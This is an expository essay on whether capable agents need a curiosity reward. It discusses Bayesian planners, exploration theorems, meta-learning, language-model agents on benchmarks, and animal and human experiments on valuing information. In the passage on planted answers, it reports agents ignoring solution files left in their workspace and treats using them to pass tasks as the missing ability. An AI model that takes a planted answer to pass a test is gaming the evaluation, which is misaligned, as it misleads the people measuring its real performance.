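Leike and Hutter give hell a probability of 1 / (1 + ε), where ε is a small number. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, any action that departs from the policy is worth at most ε / (1 + ε). The agent therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε from it. With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that pulling B would ruin everything, and it keeps pulling A because the 0.6 it gets from A is far more than ε.

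A long horizon, which made even an unpromising lever worth trying, doesn't help here because the feared loss grows as fast as the possible gain. The agent learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately, but never learns about the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter show that it can get stuck on any lever that gives some reward on average. In a task that rewards predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, it can be right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin flip.

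There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next digit does succeed at the prediction task, because the threat of a terrible future doesn't affect it. Bayes-optimal agents also learn to act optimally in a large class of environments where they can recover from any mistake, provided their effective horizon grows without limit.

The dogmatic prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural, but they found no accepted definition of a natural prior. One possible test is whether programs translate easily between the prior's programming language and an ordinary one. With ε at 0.01, an ordinary program needs at most seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language, so that direction of the test would hardly exclude the dogmatic prior. An AI trained on human records could also pick up a false warning that nobody had checked. Its caution would then look the same as the sensible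 caution that keeps people from testing whether a mushroom is poisonous.

Leike and Hutter suggest that adding an exploration component can reduce the problem, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about Thompson sampling. One such agent, BayesExp, explores for a period whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold, whether or not the knowledge is useful. This is close to a curiosity drive, and it provides a guarantee that planning from a prior cannot. However, Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

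### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that any asymptotically optimal agent faces this danger. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could achieve from its current position eventually shrinks to zero. The strong version requires this of the gap at each time, and the weak version only of the gap's average over time. The standard is fairly lenient, since an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it by doing as well as possible there.

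Under the theorem for the strong version, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would have at least some minimum chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated once its own destruction is inaccessible, because a real-world agent in that position would have lost much of its power to act.

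The main step in the proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the hospital robot passes the same staircase every day and has driven off the top step five times. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the sixth attempt. The robot can't rule out that environment, and it has to do well in every computable environment, so it must try again. The same argument applies after six attempts and after six thousand. If each attempt has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and with unlimited attempts the chance falls to zero.

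The proof assumes the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action with almost maximal rewards forever. A robot that had found one could stop exploring, since nothing could be much better. Cohen and colleagues show that three known agents of this kind, including BayesExp and one that uses Thompson sampling, try everything even without the assumption. The weak version has a similar theorem about situations that recur regularly.

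The theorem sets no date by which the disaster must happen, so it can't be used to predict what a robot will do in its first year. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A designer who can rule out rewards at the bottom of the stairs avoids its conclusion, but risks ruling out something true. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

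A Bayes-optimal planner isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Cohen and colleagues give an example of one that stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown step and then pays 1 forever, though with probability 1/2 it never starts paying. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance that the second action already pays. Using the average reward per step, weighted by the discount, trying it is worth

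0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent should then leave it alone for good, although there is a small chance that it starts paying later. Cohen and colleagues regard it as reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

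A planner without a curiosity drive may miss something valuable, but one that must never miss anything will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself in a dangerous world. Missed opportunities are therefore weak evidence that a planner needs more curiosity. They matter most where mistakes are minor and reversible, which is also where extra exploration does the least harm.

Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent called Mentee that plans for itself but leaves exploring to a mentor, such as a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. However, the exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and the proof assumes that the mentor's way of acting is among those Mentee considers possible.

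### Rewards for a limited agent

Every real planner has limited time and memory. Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued that a designer with such an agent may do best to give it a reward function that differs from the designer's own goal. They treated the choice of reward function as a design problem of its own:

best reward function = the R that maximises E[ designer's reward earned by an agent that pursues R ]

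If the agent could plan perfectly, the designer could do no better than to reward it for the goal itself, but a different reward may make up for imperfect planning. Similarly, animals pursue food, warmth and perhaps knowledge, although natural selection favours them only for leaving descendants.

The agent that looks only one pull ahead at the two levers is an example of this. Its designer wants only the payments, but a bonus of 0.25 for pulling an untried lever lets the agent earn as much as a full planner over a thousand pulls.

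The best reward function also depends on which tasks the agent will face. If a task lasts only one pull, the bonus makes the agent lose 0.19 on average. If the agent faces a mixture of one-pull and thousand-pull tasks and can't tell them apart, the bonus is worth including only if more than about one task in 470 lasts a thousand pulls.

By the same argument, the designer has a reason to drop the bonus as the agent's planning improves, and BAMCP's results show that planning can improve a good deal. Guez and colleagues also point out that an agent's early behaviour depends heavily on the exact size of the bonus, both with Kolter and Ng's bonus and with a different one by Sorg, Singh and Lewis. They found it hard to express detailed prior knowledge as a bonus, while a Bayesian planner can use it directly.

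A limited agent doesn't always need more curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues show that the reward an agent loses, compared with a Bayes-optimal one, is the sum of what it loses each time its estimates lead it to a worse action. An added reward helps only if it corrects those choices. Common learning programs don't account for the value of information, so novelty bonuses often help them. Other programs overestimate the value of risky states, so their designers add penalties, for example when a robot bends a joint too far. A planner that overestimates what it can learn from the staircase would also do better with a penalty for approaching it.

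## Can an agent become a capable planner without a curiosity reward?

A hospital robot that has stopped at 200 stains can estimate the value of stopping at the next one. On its first day it has no record to estimate from, and a program that starts with random settings can't even recognize a stain. Byrnes thinks this early stage is when an agent needs a curiosity drive.

### The start of training

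In an argument last revised in January 2026, Byrnes imagines an AGI that already knows a lot about the world and itself and is trying to invent a better solar cell. It would look for new information and surprises, much as a curious person does, because it had learned from experience that this helps with inventing solar cells. An agent early in training has no such experience. It can't see that reading a physics book might lead to a solar cell, because it doesn't know what either is. Byrnes therefore thinks the reward function has to lead the agent towards useful experience at first, and that programmers can probably turn the curiosity reward off later.

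A commenter worried that an AI without a curiosity drive would stop noticing things. While rescuing somebody from a fire, it might overlook a fire hose or fail to feel the floor getting hot. Byrnes replied that the same worry would apply to a chess program with no drive to protect its queen. He argued that if an observer can see that the AI adapts its decisions too little, a sufficiently intelligent and self-aware AI can see it too and correct for it. His argument only applies to an AI that can judge its own thinking, which an agent can't do at the start of training.

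Byrnes thinks curiosity alone would not be enough either, because it has no direction. An agent might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. Or it could ignore the outside world and run Rule 110 in its head. Rule 110 is a simple recipe for turning one row of 0s and 1s into the next, and its patterns are endlessly complex, so the agent would always find something new. A reward for learning progress keeps an agent from getting stuck on television static, but it might not help here, because the agent would really be learning. Byrnes suggests adding a second reward for attending to people and their speech, which may also be needed only early on. He cites evidence that the human brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces, and he thinks a program that merely detects human language would be trivial to write.

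He expects a curiosity reward to be necessary for three reasons. Curiosity rewards helped programs play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, people and much simpler animals seem to have an innate curiosity drive, and he thinks any evolution-like search over reward functions would arrive at a curiosity reward. All three reasons concern learners that start with very little knowledge. The Atari evidence has also weakened, because Mhammedi and Cohan's method needs a measure of novelty but doesn't reward the final game-playing agent for novelty.

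Another commenter, in a long exchange with Byrnes, argued that drives for curiosity or empowerment are close to unavoidable in any AGI, mainly because rewards are sparse. A program rewarded only for its score fails on some Atari games, and the real world gives no score. Nearly every long-term goal requires knowledge and control, so a designer can reward those directly and let the agent learn before it has achieved anything. He didn't think such an agent would be safe, and said that any reasonable designer would use the drive only to get learning started. Byrnes disagreed about empowerment, arguing that a curious agent can learn within its own lifetime that control is useful.

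The commenter's argument also counts against a permanent curiosity drive. If knowledge helps with nearly every goal, an agent that can see this has a reason to seek knowledge even without a reward. The drive is useful only while the agent can't see how knowledge helps. As an example, he said that babies have no concept of death, so most people's wish to avoid dying must be learned.

### Ways to do without the drive

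Byrnes is thinking of one agent that learns from its own experience. Gwern Branwen, who explained animal curiosity as an answer to the limits of animal bodies, argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that machines have several other sources of the same knowledge:

- They can learn from records of other agents, such as the enormous amount of video of people doing things, including idiotic stunts.
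- They can train in simulations that vary from one run to the next, so that reality seems like one more variation.
- They can pool the experience of a large fleet, in which somebody will run into almost everything.
- They can take an occasional random action.
- They can each act on a different guess about the world and share the results.

The last three work better for a fleet than for a single agent. Suppose a thousand robots face identical copies of the two levers and tell each other what happens. Each normally pulls A but picks a lever at random 1% of the time. At least one robot has a 99% chance of trying B in the first round, and then they all know which kind it is. A robot on its own would need about 200 pulls on average to try B by accident.

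If each robot instead draws its own guess from the fleet's shared beliefs, about 300 of them will believe that B is good and pull it. This lowers the fleet's expected payment by 57, but from the next round on the fleet gains an average of 90 per round, so it is ahead almost immediately. None of these robots is curious. Branwen describes such agents as closed-minded fanatics, each committed to one theory of the world until it succeeds or is destroyed.

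Random actions stop working when a discovery takes a long sequence of correct ones. If a robot has four possible moves and a reward lies 20 exact moves away, a random attempt has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of reaching it, and using a thousand robots barely helps. Committing to a guess works better, because a robot that guesses the right route follows it to the end. But a fleet that explores this way will lose some robots, which is acceptable only if the wrecks hurt nobody else. A robot that learns from videos of stunts still relies on the curious or reckless people who made them.

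Byrnes and Branwen disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes's argument is about an agent that begins with no knowledge and no one to learn from, while most of Branwen's substitutes for a curiosity reward give the agent knowledge or someone to learn from. When a reader asked Byrnes whether designers could start from a trained language model, he didn't reject the idea, and pointed to a similar plan of his own. He also thinks today's language models are too different from the brain-like systems he has in mind to provide much evidence about them. So evidence that language models manage without a built-in curiosity drive can't refute his claim about brain-like systems.

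### Learning to explore from payments alone

Branwen bases his case on a view he sums up as "Reward is Enough", the title of a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. Their hypothesis is that an agent will acquire abilities such as perception, memory and planning because they help it earn reward. Singh had earlier argued that a limited agent may need a reward different from its designer's goal. In Branwen's version, curiosity has no special status. Agents learn to explore if exploring increases their reward, and otherwise they don't. They also learn to use memory only if the world changes at a suitable pace, because in a world that hardly changes they can memorise the solution.

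Memory-based meta-learning tests this view. An outer program trains a neural network on many related tasks, adjusting it only to increase its reward in each. The network has a memory, so it can act on what has just happened within a task.

The lever example shows why exploration might appear. Suppose the network plays many thousands of games, and B is the good kind in 30% of them. In games of at least four pulls, trying B first earns more on average, as it does for the Bayes-adaptive planner, so training favours it even though the network gets no reward for information. In shorter games, training favours never trying B. The network needs its memory to use the result of its first pull.

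A smaller version of Byrnes's problem with the start of training arises here, because trying B helps only if the network already makes good use of the result. Suppose that after trying B, it picks the better lever on each later pull with probability c. Those pulls are then worth 0.32 + 0.37c each, and in a game of ten pulls the network does better than with A alone only if c is above about 0.81. A half-trained network that tries B and then too often picks the worse lever earns less than one that never tries B, so training can eliminate exploration before the network has learned to use the results.

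With two levers, early random behaviour probably solves this problem, since the network will pull B by accident often enough to learn what to do next. Random behaviour may not solve it in a task where exploration takes many steps. The cancelling bonus that Lidayan and colleagues gave their network during training helps in such tasks without changing the best strategy.

RL², a 2016 method, trained networks in this way, with a memory that carried over from one attempt at a task to the next. On small problems, the networks performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms with proofs of good performance. VariBAD used the same kind of training but also had the network learn an explicit estimate of which task it was in. In the most direct test, in 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on small prediction and lever problems where they could calculate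 the best behaviour. The two behaved almost alike, and each could approximately simulate the other. So an agent can learn good exploration from task reward alone, at least on small problems and after training on many similar ones.

That training itself provides a lot of experience. A network trained on ten-pull games, with B good in only one game in a hundred, would learn never to try an unfamiliar lever, and would still avoid unfamiliar levers in a room where they were usually good. The designer's choice of training games therefore partly substitutes for a curiosity reward.

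*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied the idea to language models. Its method, LaMer, optimises reward across several episodes rather than one, and has the model reflect on feedback between attempts. A poor first attempt can then increase total reward if it reveals something useful for the next. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, LaMer improved performance by 11% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The trained models also adapted better to harder or unfamiliar tasks. Here, too, the model began with far more knowledge than Byrnes's newborn agent.

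### What language-model agents do with the unknown

Language models without further training explored poorly in early experiments with levers, although one might expect them to explore well because they have read what curious people wrote. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models including GPT-4 played with two to five levers that paid at random. Some were explicitly told to explore, while those given only a general goal often settled early on a worse lever.

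Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from using it. Their game has four buttons that light up red or green. One lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times and then names the biased one. Pressing earns nothing, so the only reason to press a particular button is to improve the final answer.

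One red raises the probability that a button is the biased one from 25% to 37.5%, and one green lowers it to 6.25%. The best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased, then name the most likely one at the end. Because the computer can calculate this strategy exactly, it can work out how much a player lost through bad presses and how much through a bad final answer.

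Perfect play wins 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study won about 61%, and the best language models did about as well, though they lost in a different way. When eight models had more room to reason before answering, their losses from poor final answers fell by 10.9 percentage points on average, while their losses from poor presses fell by only 3.0. Several of them drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its evidence less well, by a clear margin in all but one case. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen.

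This is a weakness in instrumental information-seeking, the ability a planner without a curiosity drive most depends on. The gap was small for the stronger models, though, and the best of them were from 2025.

### Planted answers

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put a task's complete solution where a language-model agent would come across it, for example in a file called solution.sh in its working folder, and counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it. The first two columns of figures below cover three models. The last gives the success rate of one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, before and after the solution was added.

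| Tasks | Saw the solution | Used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90% | under 7% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

In AppWorld, the help text described a command that returned the complete solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%. It solved only 40.5% of these tasks unaided, so the information it ignored could have raised its success rate by almost 60 percentage points, and getting it would have taken one step.

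Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity, but even a planner with no curiosity would have read the file to finish the task. The agents lacked the habit of asking whether something unexpected might help. Some may also have left the solution alone because developers train models not to cheat on tests, and running a command that reveals the answer looks like cheating.

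Other results suggest that inattention was at least part of the cause. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. Removing an editing tool, which left the agent with only a command line, roughly doubled use of the planted solution on SWE-Bench. The researchers suspect that agents with the editor go straight to editing and look around less. An instruction to investigate every discovered file worked best of the prompts they tried, and it was also the best prompt on the original Terminal-Bench, which had no planted solution. Even with the best settings, the agents ignored the solution in most runs.

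Training made a difference too. One copy of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model was trained on AppWorld tasks, and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld with planted solutions, the AppWorld-trained copy succeeded on 44.2% of single attempts and the broadly trained copy on 34.5%. But the AppWorld-trained copy used the planted solutions less often, and with ten attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 65.8% of tasks, against 69.0% for the broadly trained copy. Narrow training had taught the AppWorld-trained copy one good way to do the tasks and made it less likely to find another. This supports Branwen's rule that agents learn to explore only where exploring increases their reward, and shows that task reward can train agents to explore less.

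### ARC-AGI-3

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest, and the strongest now explore unfamiliar games very well. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players can learn the objective only by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, lists exploration as one of the four abilities they test. People can solve all the games.

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions used for all companies, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of keeping track of long tasks. At its highest setting and with OpenAI's method, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.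 ARC Prize, which runs the test, had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

Much of the difference between conditions came from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Memory is one of Branwen's requirements for curiosity to be useful, since an agent that forgets what it found has little reason to look.

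A designer can also supply the judgement about where to look. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a program that models a game using probabilities, ordinary language and code, then uses the model to guide exploration. With this program, a comparatively weak language model improved a great deal at building models of the games and reasoning about cause and effect. The program plans what to investigate but doesn't reward the language model for curiosity.

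Astra's score doesn't prove that a capable agent needs no curiosity reward, because ARC Prize tested the finished model and OpenAI does not disclose its full training recipe. OpenAI may have used a novelty bonus, training across several attempts as in LaMer, practice on many similar games, or only rewards for finished tasks, and any of these could produce a model that explores unfamiliar games efficiently. Astra also started with knowledge from human writing, which none of the Atari programs had.

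The games also suit an agent that reasons. They are deterministic, so an agent can learn for certain what an action does in a given situation by trying it once, as with one pull of lever B. They contain no static for an agent to get stuck on. The score counts actions, so looking around for its own sake would lower it. Astra used few actions, which is some evidence against a strong general attraction to novelty, but a weaker attraction, or one that appears only when there is no task, would not show up in these results.

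### Sampling and curiosity

Some developers give language models a curiosity bonus. One method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (2025), rewards a model for answers to which it assigns low probability. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object that this rewards unusual text, and that a model can get the bonus without learning how the world responds to its actions. Their group includes Schmidhuber, who first proposed rewarding agents for their prediction errors.

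Their wider claim is that today's language-model agents don't explore curiously at all. Once training ends, the model is a fixed function from the text in front of it (its context) to probabilities for the next piece of text. Randomising the output, searching through many answers or looking things up changes what goes into the function or how the agent picks from its output, while the function stays the same. They would reserve the word "curious" for an agent that

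- predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions,
- improves those predictions from what it observes during the task,
- chooses actions partly because they should improve the predictions, and
- keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

An agent that also decides for itself what to investigate would be curious in an open-ended way. For example, when studying a new material, an agent that merely samples comes up with varied ideas, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent keeps competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would give it the most information.

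The fixed-function argument is weaker than it seems, because a Bayes-optimal agent's policy is also a fixed function, from its history to its next action. The agent learns because its history grows. The networks that Mikulik and colleagues tested worked the same way, with their weights frozen. Amayuelas and colleagues consider a version of this objection. They grant that a model may form and update predictions within its context, much as a Bayesian would, but reply that it doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that whatever it learned disappears when the text leaves its context.

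The second half of that reply is right about a bare model, but a task that fits in the context doesn't need anything more lasting. The first half is a claim about behaviour, and their evidence for it is thin. They cite Engländer and colleagues to show that agents with tools don't learn from what they observe, but that study measured whether agents used a planted answer, not whether their predictions improved. Given a setup where it could write and run its own code, Astra wrote a program for one maze-like game that checked its predictions against what happened. That resembles the first two conditions, whatever the fixed function does.

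They also discuss reinforcement learning after the initial training, which does change the model's parameters. They answer that these changes come between tasks, too late to guide the next action in the current one. Meta-learning is harder for them to dismiss, and they acknowledge that it brings learning closer to the moment of action.

Three existing systems come close to their standard. One, WorldLLM, keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language and revises them as it observes the results of its actions, with no task reward. It worked best when rewarded for prediction errors. Rewarding it for learning progress, which should be the better signal, worked less well because learning progress was hard to estimate. Even agents built to be curious therefore face the same estimation problem as planners.

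The most useful part of the proposal may be its tests, which work on systems whose internals nobody can inspect. To test whether an agent acts to learn, an experimenter offers it two actions that are about equally useful for the task and sees whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the curiosity signal. A planner that seeks information only for its task has no such signal and should show no preference when the information can't help with the task. It would fail this test and so not count as curious by this definition, but it would still explore well.

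Amayuelas and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion about systems like Astra than their title suggests. They write that until somebody runs such tests, we can say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in these systems, not that they lack it. The same caution applies to citing Astra as a capable planner without a curiosity drive.

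## How to tell a drive from a calculation in animals and people

Researchers have to infer a monkey's reward function from its choices, and most choices don't show whether the monkey is following a drive or a calculation. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, a philosophy lecture on curiosity, cites a 1925 experiment in which rats went 24 hours without food and then returned to cages with food and fresh bedding. They ignored the food and explored the bedding first. This looks like curiosity, but a hungry planner might also check a changed home for danger or better food. An experimenter has to find situations in which a drive and a calculation lead to different choices.

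### Four tests

Suppose the agent has to pull lever B once, and somebody offers to tell it beforehand which payment it will get. A planner with only the task reward should pay nothing for this, because knowing won't change the payment. An agent with a curiosity reward will pay up to the size of that reward.

The experimenter can also shorten the horizon. The planner tries B only when it has at least four pulls left, while a short-sighted agent with a fixed bonus ignores the number of pulls. But a planner can also have a bonus. With a bonus of 0.15 for trying B, it would try B with two pulls left (1.25 against 1.20) but not with one (0.56 against 0.60). Exploration that grows with the horizon is therefore evidence that an agent calculates, but not that it lacks a drive. The clearest test for a drive is the last pull, when the agent can't use anything it learns.

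Both designs stop seeking information when they must give up too much reward to get it. Changing the stakes is therefore a more useful test, since larger rewards raise the value of a useful answer but not the size of a fixed bonus. The last test is to show the agent pure noise, such as the static on the noisy television.

| Test | Planner with only a task reward | Agent with a permanent curiosity reward |
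|---|---|---|
| Information that can change no choice | pays nothing | pays up to its bonus |
| Shorter horizon | explores less, and not at all on the last turn | may explore even on the last turn |
| Larger payments | pays more for useful information | has the same bonus, which now counts for less |
| Pure noise | ignores it | keeps watching if the reward is for prediction error, and loses interest if it is for information gain |

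### Paying for useless news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave two macaques the first of these tests. A monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later got either a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability. Its choice had no effect on the drink. One colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a meaningless shape. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost always.

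The researchers ran a second version to test whether the monkeys wanted to know what was coming because it let them get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more. In this version, a later shape always revealed the drink well before it arrived, so the monkeys could choose only whether to find out immediately or after a delay. Both still preferred to find out immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too. The researchers also recorded from 47 brain cells that they took to be dopamine neurons. The cells that responded to signs of more water also responded to the colour that meant information was coming.

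The information in this experiment was free, so even a slight preference could have produced a choice rate near 100%. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how much people and monkeys would give up for information. They asked 565 people to choose between gambles presented in pairs. Each gamble showed four stacks of coins, and the person would win one of them at random. The gamble's colour indicated whether the person would find out immediately which one. The instructions made clear that knowing could not change the result.

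People chose the informative gamble 69% of the time and were willing to pay about 1 cent for the information, or 17% of the average gamble's expected payment. Four monkeys did a similar task for juice, and one of them gave up 16%. A planner with only a task reward should give up nothing for the information.

But the human figure probably overstates the wish to know. People would pay 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain payment, but also 0.72 cents when all four stacks were the same, so there was nothing to find out. The researchers suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their account. Only the difference, about a third of a cent, clearly depends on uncertainty.

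The way the price varied is more informative. Suppose one gamble pays 2 or 10 cents with equal probability, and another pays 2, 6 or 10 cents with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. By Shannon's measure, the first gamble has 1 bit of uncertainty and the second has 1.5 bits, so an agent rewarded for each bit it gained would value information about the second more. People and monkeys valued information more for gambles like the first, whose payments vary more around their average.

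This would be a sensible preference if the information were useful. If a person could swap either gamble for a certain 6 cents after hearing the answer, the answer would be worth 2 cents for the first gamble and 1 cent for the second. The monkeys also valued information more when it came earlier, as did a separate group of people, and useful information is better when it comes earlier. These animals seem to value useless information roughly as they should value useful information, as though a built-in preference replaced the calculation.

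The researchers also found that many cells in the lateral habenula, a small, ancient part of the brain, combined information and juice into a single value. A weak electric current there changed the monkeys' choices as if it had made an offer less attractive. We would expect this if information were rewarding in itself, but a brain that wrongly expected the information to be useful would also have to add its value to that of the juice.

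### Electric shocks

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, tested how much people would risk to learn something trivial. They showed 32 people films of magic tricks, each followed by a wheel of fortune with a chance of winning between about 17% and 83%. The participants wore electrodes throughout. Those who gambled and won might learn the trick's secret after the experiment, while those who lost expected an electric shock.

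People gambled less often when a shock was more likely and more often when they were more curious about the magic trick. On other trials, the participants, who had come hungry, could gamble for food. In the first experiment, curiosity and the desire for food did not clearly differ in their effect on gambling. In a later experiment with 61 people in brain scanners, the desire for food had the stronger effect, but curiosity still made people more willing to gamble. About half the group got trivia questions instead of magic tricks, with similar results.

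Curiosity might have made people underestimate the danger, so the team asked another 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding. Their estimates tracked the odds on the wheel, and the analysis strongly favoured the view that curiosity did not affect the estimates. Curious people apparently took the risk even though they understood it.

Even so, a participant might expect to entertain friends with a magic trick's secret, so this test is less clean than the coin gambles. Nagel describes an experiment that leaves less room for such a use, in which Hsee and Ruan left people in a room with thirty pens. Ten pens with red stickers always gave a mild shock when clicked, ten with green stickers never did, and ten with yellow stickers might or might not. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green together. Each yellow pen resembles lever B, since one click should show which kind it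 is, but the participants had no later choice that the answer could improve. Boredom may have made them click something, though Nagel points out that they could have had variety by choosing between red and green pens.

### Horizon, stakes and noise

People also respond to the horizon. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had people play two slot machines with different average payments. The experimenters chose the first four plays, so in some games the player had seen one result from one machine and three from the other. The player then had either one free choice or six. People with six choices were more likely to start with the machine they knew less about. Their choices were also more random, so they picked the machine with the lower average more often.

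A fixed bonus can't explain this change, since the unfamiliar machine is equally unfamiliar in both cases. Thompson sampling can't either, because it ignores how many choices remain. People must take some account of how long they can use what they learn. They also pay for news they can't use, so the two kinds of experiment suggest that people have both a preference for information and some ability to calculate its value.

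Hunger changes how much food is worth, so it provides a simple way to test whether exploration depends on the stakes. Nagel reports a 2006 study in which octopuses touched clams more when they were hungry but explored plastic toys just as eagerly whether hungry or not. If they had been searching the toys for food, hunger should have made them explore the toys more.

Results with noise vary by task, but they count against a simple reward for prediction error. Nagel cites research showing that infants attend most to moderately unpredictable events, and that adults are most curious about trivia questions when they are about half sure of the answer. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a review of animal experiments, finds that learning progress is the closest match. Infants look longer at sequences from which they are learning fastest, and adults playing online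 games organise their exploration in a similar way. A planner would also lose interest in noise, so this test is better evidence of which drive people might have than of whether they have one.

### Other explanations

The preference for information that can't be used doesn't have to come from a reward for knowledge. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say they can't identify the psychological mechanism from their experiment.

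Animals may seek information because they like good news. A shape that regularly comes before a big drink becomes attractive itself, and an animal that responds more strongly to this shape than to one that signals a bad outcome will choose the option that produces both. Pigeons fit this account well, since they seem to have no interest in signals that announce only bad outcomes. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) tested the desire for good news separately from the desire for knowledge. Two monkeys first saw a cue that meant a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of reward, and could then search for a second cue that showed whether the reward would come. A monkey that wants knowledge should search after the 50% cue, while one that likes good news should also search after the 100% cue, when it has nothing left to learn. The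 study concluded that both motives guided the monkeys' eye movements.

A related explanation is that waiting for something nice is itself pleasant. But if a monkey's pleasure is proportional to the drink it expects, information doesn't change its average pleasure. The monkey looks forward to a big drink half the time and a small one the other half, which is as pleasant on average as always looking forward to an average drink. Anticipation can explain the preference for advance information only if good news adds more pleasure than bad news takes away. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) assumes that the surprise of the news makes the waiting more pleasant, and the resulting model reproduces the monkeys' choices. A later brain-imaging study, *The value of what's to come* (2020), linked people's liking for advance information to brain signals that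 track the pleasure of anticipation.

Anticipation is harder to use as an explanation when the outcome is already settled. According to Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, people have a strong urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer may make them regret their choice. They may still be hoping to learn that they chose well.

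Different people may also have different motives. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) paid people the sum of the prizes from two lotteries and let them find out one of the prizes early. Finding out could not change the payment. Someone who wants an accurate picture should ask about the lottery with the wider range of prizes, and someone who wants to feel good should ask about the one likely to pay more. The study found both kinds of people, so an average over many participants may describe few of them well.

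Another possibility is that animals follow a rule that works outside the laboratory. Suppose a starling finds food at one kind of spot one time in five, after a wait of 10 seconds. If a sign shows at once whether food is coming, the bird can leave when it isn't and wait only when it is. Ignoring travel time between spots, it gets as much food per second as it would from a spot that always had food. In the laboratory, the bird can't save time by leaving, so following the rule gets it less food. Ajuwon and colleagues describe a model of this kind, which Vasconcelos and others designed to explain why starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food. Pigeons also prefer it. Rats stop choosing it when it means giving up a lot of food, and the original model could not explain why.

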